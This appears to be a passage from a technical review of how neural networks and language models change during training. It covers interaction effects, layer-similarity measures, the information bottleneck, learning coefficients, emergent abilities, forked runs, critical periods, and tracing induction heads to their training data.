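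The second phase coincided with a growing gap between test loss and training loss. This is partly by definition, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues set the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to grow. The more informative finding is that just before that epoch, most of the networks had almost only the smallest combinations. Test accuracy could still improve afterwards, so the second phase is not purely overfitting.

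Separate evidence from mislabelled examples fits the idea that large combinations of input parts help networks memorise exceptions. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training examples wrong labels, the networks used much larger combinations for those examples than for ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues randomised 1% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR10 and 5% in the bird dataset to make overfitting more visible, but they also saw both phases on datasets with unchanged labels.

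### Deriving the second phase

This is another form of simplicity bias, with complexity measured by the number of parts in a combination. Ren and colleagues derived the order of the second phase in three steps:

- They write the output on each masked input as a sum of weights, one for each combination whose parts are all visible. This step is exact.
- They treat training as a linear regression that has to find these weights. The targets are the fully trained network's own outputs, so the correct weights w* are that network's effects.
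- They assume that noise disturbs the effects partway through training and fades as training continues. The effect of a set T combines 2^|T| outputs, so if each output has independent noise of variance σ², the effect has noise of variance 2^|T|·σ².

The weights that minimise the expected squared error are then

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿD)⁻¹JᵀJ·w*

Here n is the number of parts, and J is a table of ones and zeros that shows which combinations are visible in which masked inputs. D is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. The noise acts like weight decay that doubles in strength with each part added to a combination, so it suppresses large combinations the most.

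The table applies the formula to the two-part example.

| Noise σ² | Effect of first part | Effect of second part | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.29 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The joint effect is the largest effect in the finished network but the smallest at high noise. While noise suppresses the joint effect, the second part temporarily has its own effect, similar to how a linear network temporarily predicts that a salmon flies.

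The derivation explains the first phase only loosely, as a move from random effects to the solution for high noise. It leaves out gradient descent, the learning rate and the network's own weights. Ren and colleagues assume that the noise declines during training, and acknowledge that they do not know how σ² relates to training time. They treat the noise in different effects as independent, although the effects are computed from many of the same outputs. They support their claim that small combinations steadily lose their relative advantage as the noise falls with numerical checks, but do not prove it.

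To compare the theory with real networks, Ren and colleagues took w* from the finished network and chose the σ² that best fitted each epoch. The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well. This gives the theory some support, because one adjustable number per epoch reproduced the interaction strengths at many sizes. But the theory needs the finished network as an input, so it cannot predict in advance what a network will learn or when.

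### Which combinations carry over to new data

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether individual interactions generalise by training a second network on the test data. They counted an interaction as generalisable if it was also salient in the second network and had the same sign. They divided training into three phases instead of two. After the initial removal, the network learns larger combinations that generalise less well, while the test loss still falls. Later, few of the new combinations generalise, and the test loss may rise.

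He and colleagues say that learning non-generalisable interactions directly causes the gap between the two losses. Their measurements show only that these interactions and the gap grow together. Preventing a network from learning the interactions and seeing whether the gap closes would give stronger evidence.

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) used the same test on two VGG-16 networks, each trained on half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. After 256 epochs, more than 70% of the strength of single-part effects was generalisable, compared with about 33% for combinations of six parts. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because there are only 10 single parts but 210 sets of six. Two unrelated networks with equal numbers of salient effects at each size would therefore agree more often on single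 parts.

Language models go through a similar sequence during fine-tuning. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many large combinations whose positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. They later gained new ones of the same kind as the gap between test and training loss grew. The paper recommends using this change to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Random initial weights explain the first phase in a new network, but they do not directly explain what these models lost, because the models were already pretrained.

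### Whether interactions are the network's inference patterns

Zhang and his co-authors regard salient interactions as the basic patterns that a network uses to reach its decisions. They point out that the interaction effects exactly reproduce the network's output on every masked input. The definition of the effects guarantees this match for any list of 1,024 outputs, including random numbers, so it is not evidence about how the network computes its outputs.

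Two networks with the same outputs on all masked inputs would also have the same interactions, even if one used the Clock algorithm for modular addition and the other used the Pizza algorithm. Ren and colleagues make a related point about older methods, where a simpler model that matches a network's outputs may not use the same inference patterns.

The main reply is that the interactions are sparse. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) argues that matching so many masked inputs with so few interactions demonstrates faithfulness. Zhang, Ren and Lou found averages of 10 to 79 salient effects per input, out of about 2,000 possible, in image classifiers, a shape classifier and language models with up to 14 billion weights. The 100 largest effects accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the outputs. The method favours sparse solutions, but it could not compress an arbitrary list of outputs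 this much, so the sparsity partly reflects the trained networks themselves.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proved that AND effects are sparse under three conditions: the network has no effects above a certain size, its average output rises as more parts become visible, and this average does not fall too steeply when parts are hidden. The proof gives an upper limit on the number of salient effects, which is weaker if positive and negative effects almost cancel. In three language models, the second condition held for 85–90% of sentences. The models averaged about 30 to 50 salient effects per sentence, while the theoretical limits were about 180 to 290.

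The same paper lists functions whose interactions are not sparse. Suppose the output is +1 when an odd number of parts is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every combination of parts then has an AND effect, and with ten parts, the effect of all ten together is −1,024. A simple rule can therefore involve every possible interaction, so the number of interactions does not measure how simple the computation is.

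The second reply is that interactions transfer between inputs and between networks. Zhang, Ren and Lou labelled nine parts of the face in 50 photographs and computed the interactions between them in a network that detects glasses. The 100 most common interactions covered, on average, 83% of the salient ones in a photograph. For motorbikes in a shape classifier, the figure was 69%. Pairs of language models also shared many effects, especially those of one or two words. This shows that the networks respond similarly when parts of the input are hidden, but their internal computations could still differ.

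The effects also depend on the filler. If a different filler raised the output for the second part alone from 0 to 1, the joint effect in the two-part example would fall from 2 to 1, even though the network and the full input had not changed. Zhang's co-authors have used sparsity as a criterion for choosing filler values. This is reasonable, but sparsity obtained this way is weaker evidence that the interactions are a property of the network.

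Computing every effect exactly is practical only for a few parts, because each added part doubles the number of masked inputs. Twenty parts require over a million masked inputs, and all 64 patches of an 8 × 8 grid would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The image experiments therefore masked only combinations of ten chosen patches and left the other 54 visible throughout, so a "large" combination was large only relative to those ten.

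Faster methods exist for inputs with few important interactions. *SPEX* (2025) searches for these interactions without trying every combination, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of model runs. Both use Fourier coefficients instead of AND effects. In the two-part example, the average output is 1.5 when the second part is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The second part's Fourier coefficient is half the difference, or 0.5 in size, although its AND effect is zero. Describing the odd-or-even rule takes every AND effect but only one Fourier coefficient.

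The success of these methods supports the finding that a few combinations account for much of a model's output, though the choice of decomposition partly determines which ones. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR effects are not the only possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function a network computes.

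## Stages of training measured across the whole network

Researchers have to know what an induction head does before they can follow one through training. Other methods of finding stages don't require knowing the mechanism. Researchers measure something every network has, such as the activity of its layers or the shape of the loss around its current weights, and look for points in training when its trend changes.

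### Which layers settle first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a way to compare two layers, or one layer at two checkpoints. Comparing them unit by unit can be misleading. Suppose one layer has the units a and b, which are uncorrelated and equally variable, and another has the units a + b and a − b. No unit in the first layer correlates with any unit in the second at more than 0.71, yet each layer contains everything in the other. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) therefore compares whole layers:

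- Run both layers on the same inputs, and record each unit's responses as a list of numbers.
- Use a singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest directions in each layer, enough to explain 99% of the variance. The rest is mostly noise.
- Find the weighted sum of directions in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
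- Average the correlations.

In the example, both correlations are 1, so the similarity is 1.

Raghu and colleagues trained two image networks on CIFAR10 and compared every layer during training with every layer at the end. Except for the very top layers, the layers reached their final representations in order, starting with those nearest the input.

Part of this order is expected because each layer computes its activity from the layer below. While the first layer is changing, the second layer's activity usually changes too, even if its own weights have stopped changing. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers stopped updating the layers one after another during training, starting from the bottom. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images, so the lower layers had apparently learned enough by the time they were frozen.

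The cause is disputed. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites a finding that early layers often converge faster because their part of the loss landscape is smoother. According to *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), it is unclear whether these layers stop changing because they have reached a good state or because useful gradients no longer reach them.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) later showed that the measure also has a problem with averaging. Many directions keep changing long after a network's performance has levelled off, while those that stabilise early stay stable, and a plain average counts them all equally. If 10 directions have a correlation of 1 and 90 unimportant ones have a correlation of 0.2, the average is only 0.28. Morcos and colleagues instead weight each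 direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. If the 10 stable directions get 90% of the weight, the similarity is 0.92. Using this measure, they found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, also have lower layers settling before higher ones.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, identified a deeper problem. Canonical correlation ignores any invertible linear change to a layer. If two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, linear combinations of their units can normally produce any pattern of responses, so even unrelated layers look identical. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure called linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

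CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two layers' responses, with each unit's average subtracted. Each row is an input and each column is a unit. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure gives more weight to directions along which the responses vary more.

They tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random initial weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% and 15.1% for two versions of SVCCA. In transformers, all the measures passed the test. Raghu and colleagues had compared checkpoints of a single network, which is an easier task, so these results weaken SVCCA as a general measure but do not overturn the order it found.

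CKA scores also need a baseline, because a high score can come from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models and found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained ones.

In language models, the early layers also settle first, but most of the others may not settle during training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) tracked Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights using another similarity measure. Only the first two layers became stable before training ended, and only in the last third of training. At the last checkpoint before the end, deeper layers resembled their final states less than earlier layers did. *Layer by Layer* (2025) likewise reports that the earliest Pythia layers change little after an initial phase, while the middle layers change most.

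*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measured how closely the outputs of language models agree when the models differ only in their random seed. Early in training, the models predict words roughly in proportion to their overall frequency, whatever the context. Agreement does not rise steadily after that, and for words that are neither frequent nor grammatical function words, it can end up lower than before training. Agreement between runs is therefore not a reliable sign of how far training has progressed.

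### Fitting and compression

The information bottleneck theory describes stages in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. For a layer's activity T and the input X,

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T given X)

where the entropy H measures uncertainty. A layer that takes four equally likely patterns, each determined by the input, carries 2 bits about it. A good representation should keep information about the label Y and discard other details of the input. The information plane plots I(X; T) against I(T; Y) for each layer as training proceeds.

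Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small tanh networks on 85% of the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. To estimate how much information each layer held about the input and the label, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell in. They saw the layers gain information about the label in the first few hundred epochs, then lose information about the input over a much longer second phase.

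They attributed the compression to noise in the gradient. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, and afterwards the variation was larger. They argued that the weights then drift randomly among solutions with low error, which erases irrelevant details of the input. They believed this compression was largely why the network did not overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the data, compression also removed information about the label.

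Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) challenged every part of this account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the compression with tanh units but not with ReLU units. The difference can be explained with a single hidden unit that computes tanh(w·x) for a normally distributed input x, with its activity sorted into 30 bins. The measured information rises from about 2.6 bits at w = 0.1 to 4.9 bits at w = 1, because the activity spreads over more bins. It then falls to 2.0 bits at w = 10 and just over 1 bit at w = 100, as nearly every input lands in one of the two outermost bins. Weight growth during training therefore makes the measured information rise and then fall.

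Because tanh is invertible, the unit's exact activity still determines x. Without bins or added noise, the information is infinite at every w. The bins are used only to measure the information, and the network doesn't compute with them. With a ReLU unit, half the inputs give zero and the rest spread over more and more bins as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found similar compression when they used the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise between batches. Deep linear networks generalised without compressing. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about them, but this happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

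The choice of estimator has remained central to the dispute. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the activity and reported that compression does not require an activation function that levels off. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes later work by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi that found no compression phase in infinitely wide networks, where the information can be computed. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), concluded that the plots often show geometric compression, in which representations move closer together. Neural collapse is an extreme case of this. In an MNIST classifier, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after fitting, and the first compression phase coincided with the fastest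 fall in the loss.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite information by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. The layer still has to be narrow for the information to be estimated accurately. A layer of 20 such units has about a million possible patterns, so 1,000 test inputs may all produce different ones, and the estimate then stays near log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits. They estimate that 10,000 inputs are enough for about ten units.

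Within these limits, they trained 375 networks on four datasets. Most lost at least a quarter of their peak information by the end of training. In one network trained on MNIST, the final information was just above log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits), which suggests that the layer had nearly reduced its activity to one pattern per digit. But networks that compressed more did not consistently generalise better, and the relationship varied with the task, architecture and weight decay.

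Compression therefore occurs in some networks, but the evidence does not support a universal second phase or the claim that compression explains generalisation. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, suggest another reason why a representation might first become richer and then simpler. Suppose the label is the product of k out of D inputs, each +1 or −1. Computing the label from the relevant k inputs requires only a number of units proportional to k. Finding those inputs from noisy gradients requires either many different hidden features or many examples. Under certain conditions on the initial weights, the number of features multiplied by the number of examples has to grow roughly as D^(k − 1). With k = 3, doubling the number of inputs quadruples this product. The extra features can become unnecessary once the network has found the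 right inputs. The result concerns an idealised learner, so it shows why temporary complexity could be useful but does not show that ordinary training follows this course.

### The volume of nearly equally good weights

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures complexity from the loss around a solution. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

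volume ∝ ε^λ

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that many ways of changing the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the first interval 10 times shorter but the second only about 3.2 times shorter.

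A bowl that curves upwards in d directions has λ = d/2. The two-weight network w₂·w₁·x has λ = 1/2 at every solution with w₁·w₂ = 1, even though sharpness varies between these solutions. The loss rises as the weights move off the curve of solutions but stays constant along it, so the data effectively constrain one weight instead of two.

The theory was developed for Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, the region around a solution with average loss L has a probability roughly proportional to

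e^(−(nL + λ ln n))

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.01 and λ = 30. The simple solution is more probable until the learner has seen about 20,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as it sees more data.

Gradient descent does not sample from these probabilities, and the number of training steps is not the number of examples, so the formula does not predict when a network will enter a new stage. Researchers can still measure λ at successive checkpoints, because it describes the loss around a set of weights regardless of the procedure that produced them.

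Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate in 2023 that starts from a checkpoint w* and explores its surroundings with gradient steps, random noise and a pull back towards w*:

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

With n = 1,000,000, an average increase of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. The formula also gives the right answer in the simple cases. If the noise makes the probability of w proportional to e^(−bw²), where b = n/ln n, the average of w² is 1/(2b), and multiplying by b gives 1/2. For w⁴, the corresponding average is 1/(4b), which gives 1/4.

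Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used this estimate to divide training into stages, placing the boundaries where the curve of λ levelled off. They then examined what changed in each stage. A small language model with two attention layers first learned bigrams, then longer common phrases, before developing previous-token heads and finally induction heads.

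They also trained a transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples and gave the best constant guess, then learned to use them. Later, the network became simpler. Some of its weights shrank to almost nothing and the estimate of λ fell, while the loss barely changed.

A single λ for the whole network does not show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured λ for one attention head at a time by varying that head's weights and holding the others fixed. Heads that ended up with similar roles had similar λ curves over training, which separated induction heads from heads that had memorised common phrases. The researchers could also use the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to see which data a head was specialising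 in.

The stages found in these studies agree with independent measurements, which is good evidence that λ tracks something real. λ is harder to estimate for large models. Each estimate requires many extra gradient computations at every checkpoint, and its value depends on the step size and on the strength of the pull towards w*. The theory defines λ at a minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, and the sampler may find weights with a lower loss than w*. Researchers also usually identify the stages after training has ended, when they can see the whole curve.

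### Sudden skills and smooth averages

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a model, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model answers correctly with probability p¹⁰, so steady gains in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

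| Accuracy per token | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden new ability in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the abilities reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, were measured with one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The jumps they studied in arithmetic largely disappeared when they used scores that gave partial credit.

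Their examples compare models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. This arithmetic does not explain every sudden change. The loss reflects every small improvement, but it also changes abruptly when induction heads form, even though the weights grow continuously.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that networks learn many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the loss looks smooth because it averages over all of them. Suppose each example needs one skill, the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of examples proportional to 1/k², and the loss on an example is 1 until the network learns that skill and 0 afterward. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n. The first skill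 removes 61% of the initial loss, but the 101st removes only about 1% of what is left, which is too little to show as a step in the curve.

The model also predicts how fast the loss falls. If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, it learns the k-th skill after a total number of examples proportional to k². After T examples, the number of skills it has learned is proportional to √T, so the loss falls as 1/√T. Other skill frequencies give other powers of T.

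Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, in which each task was to tell whether a particular set of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. The evidence is weaker for language models because nobody knows the list of skills in advance. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, and some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. As models grew, the loss on some individual tokens fell abruptly, but on others it fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills.

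POLCA looks for such groups over the course of training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) describe it in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. The method splits each example's change in loss among chosen directions in the space of weights. For a small step Δθ and a direction b of length 1, the contribution is approximately

(slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance that the step moves along b)

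If a step moves the weights by 0.1 along b, the loss falls by 0.2 on an example with a slope of −2 and rises by 0.2 on one with a slope of +2, so their average loss does not change. POLCA adds up these changes for each example over training and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

In arithmetic and natural-language tasks, Kangaslahti and colleagues found groups of examples that a model learned abruptly while the overall loss fell smoothly. Many of these groups corresponded to interpretable skills. This supports the idea that averages hide sudden changes, but it does not imply that all learning is sudden. With enough examples and directions, some groups will show a sharp drop by chance. A stronger test is to define the skill from one group and check whether new examples of the same skill improve at the same moment.

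## Interventions on training and predictions made in advance

Checkpoints can show that induction heads form just as language models get better at using context, but a third change could have caused both. Barez and colleagues point out that switching off the heads after they have formed can't show that their formation caused the improvement either. To test that, researchers have to change the training itself, as they did in the smeared-key and clamping experiments.

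### Forked runs

In a forked run, researchers copy a checkpoint and change one factor for one of the copies, such as the order of the remaining data. They then continue training both copies and compare the results. The copies share a history up to the fork, so any difference between them must come from something that happened after it.

One way to compare them is to mix the two sets of weights in different proportions and measure the error of each mixture. This traces the straight line between the two networks:

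barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two networks

Networks with almost no barrier between them are linearly mode connected.

A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. The two-weight network w₂·w₁·x fits the target f = x at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). The saddle point (0, 0) is halfway between them, and there the output is zero and, for x = 1, the loss is ½. Larger networks have similar barriers because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output.

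Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forked runs to find out when the outcome of training stops depending on chance. The two copies in each pair saw the data in different orders and with different random alterations to the images. They called a network stable if the barrier between the copies was below two percentage points. A small MNIST network was stable from the start. When they forked larger networks at the start, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, but these networks were stable when forked later in training.

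| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR10 experiments, training every copy for the full length after the fork, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiments. The table uses error on test images. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step they tried.

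In a pruning experiment, the researchers trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step and trained it again. Heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. For the larger networks, this usually meant resetting the weights to a point early in training instead of to their initial values. A ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights remaining fell 3.2 percentage points short of full accuracy when the researchers reset those weights to their initial values.

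### Barriers and mechanisms

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still rely on different properties of the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. They added a small box to CIFAR10 photographs, at a position that depended on the label. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored them. The researchers could connect the two kinds of network by a curved path of low loss but not by a straight one, even after renumbering the hidden units to match.

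They conjecture that if no straight path of low loss connects two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries such as swapped units, the networks must use different mechanisms. They showed this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their experiments support it in larger networks. Two networks joined by such a path can still use different mechanisms. Frankle and colleagues didn't allow for swapped units when comparing their copies, so the loss barriers they found early in training don't by themselves show that the copies had learned different mechanisms.

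The conjecture matters for fine-tuning, which often leaves a network linearly connected to its starting point. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method designed to create a barrier.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|
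| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks performed equally well on images without boxes. But when an image had a box, the first network still classified it by the box, even if the photograph showed something else.

The barrier method raises the loss between the new weights and the old ones. It also makes each class's average representation similar with and without the box. Both parts were important for the result, so the experiment is not a clean test of the conjecture. A barrier can move a network away from its old mechanism, but something else has to determine which mechanism replaces it.

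### Critical periods

Some early changes to the data have effects that later training can't undo. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, blurred CIFAR10 images at the start of training by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained the network for another 160 epochs on sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much worse, with up to three times the normal error.

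To find the most sensitive period, they blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly. Blurring late in training had little or no effect.

The effect also depended on the kind of change. Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that there is no fine detail to detect.

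The researchers connect the critical period with Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's output probabilities. During normal training, Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, closely matching the network's sensitivity to blur. After a long period of training on blurred images, most of it was in the top layer. It moved to the middle layers if the researchers removed the blur early, but stayed in the top layer if they removed it late. This fits their explanation that a network loses the ability to reorganise itself. The evidence is still correlational, because they did not change the Fisher information separately to see whether the critical period moved.

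### A chaotic beginning

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with the same initial weights and the same noise, then shifted one copy's weights by a total of about 0.0000001. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10, a shift before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier between the copies, which later disagreed on many predictions. The same shift after that step had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues call this the chaos effect.

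The transition came at around step 100 to 500 in ResNet-20, earlier than in VGG-16. Frankle and colleagues, however, found that VGG-16 became stable first. The experiments used different disturbances and measures, so neither establishes a universal point when the outcome becomes fixed.

When two copies of a network are forked early in training, chaos can make them diverge after any tiny change, so a difference between one pair is weak evidence about the factor the researchers meant to test. They need several pairs, including some that differ only by chance.

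After the transition, the network keeps learning, but within limits. Zhou and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one example changes the outputs on others. Its distance from the kernel at a chosen step first grew and then levelled off, as if it were moving inside a narrow cone. This cone effect differs from lazy training, in which the kernel hardly changes. When they switched partway through to linearised training, which holds the kernel fixed, test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even after step 2,000, so the changes inside the cone were still improving the network. All of these experiments used image classifiers.

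### What varies between language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The main course of learning was very similar across seeds. Models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. By step 10,000, probes for grammar, names and other linguistic information had nearly reached their final accuracy. The timing was also similar across model sizes, which supports using small models to study when such information appears.

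The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models all favoured the same wrong answers, and then settled near 0.5. If each of four answers is equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore follow the same accuracy curve while choosing different answers.

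Two of the ten largest models had spikes in their loss and sudden drops in accuracy. The researchers divided each run into five states using statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance. The two failing runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell.

This did not work as an early warning. A regression on the number of checkpoints spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final performance among the largest models, but it was fit to only ten runs, two of which were very different from the rest. Predicting reliably from only the first part of each run required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save only about 16% of the training.

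### Tracing a circuit to its training data

Researchers can also intervene on the training examples. Mechanistic Data Attribution, the method that Chen and colleagues used to speed up and slow down induction heads, estimates how much each example contributes to a particular component:

influence = −(∇L)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇s

L is the loss on the training example, and s is a score for the component's behaviour, such as how well a head finds earlier occurrences of a token. ∇L and ∇s are their slopes with respect to the component's own weights only. H contains the curvature of the loss, which matters because an example moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves steeply. For a single weight with a loss slope of −2, a score slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 4, the influence is 2 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.25, so training more on this example should raise the score.

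This is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Around the time the heads formed, the researchers either ignored or repeated the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the total. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

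Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless strings. They were spread evenly through the training data, so induction heads didn't appear suddenly because useful text had suddenly arrived. The heads still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in the window. Models trained with and without the influential examples eventually reached similar scores. These examples therefore mainly affect how fast induction heads form, and ordinary text is enough to produce the heads.

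In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and got worse when they formed later. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the original observation that the two appeared at the same time. But repetitive text might also teach a model to use context in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Their method also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a training example helps an induction head by first improving the previous-token head it depends on.

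The researchers then used a language model to turn the common patterns into programs that generate artificial training examples. Patterns found with the smallest model raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% at the end of the training window. They raised the largest model's score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns found with the largest model. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers identified influential examples but did not retrain the models to test the examples' effect.

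### Removing knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Barez and colleagues, O'Brien's group trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using different filters to remove text related to dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did not acquire that knowledge, and it was difficult to instill through later fine-tuning. By contrast, attempts to remove knowledge after training may only suppress its use.

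This experiment shows that the filtered text was a cause of the model's knowledge, but not how the model stored or used that knowledge. Filtering can also affect what a model learns from the remaining text. Barez and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting some people's personal information increased memorisation of other people's. Researchers therefore need to test more than the knowledge they meant to remove.

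### Forecasts and retrospective warnings

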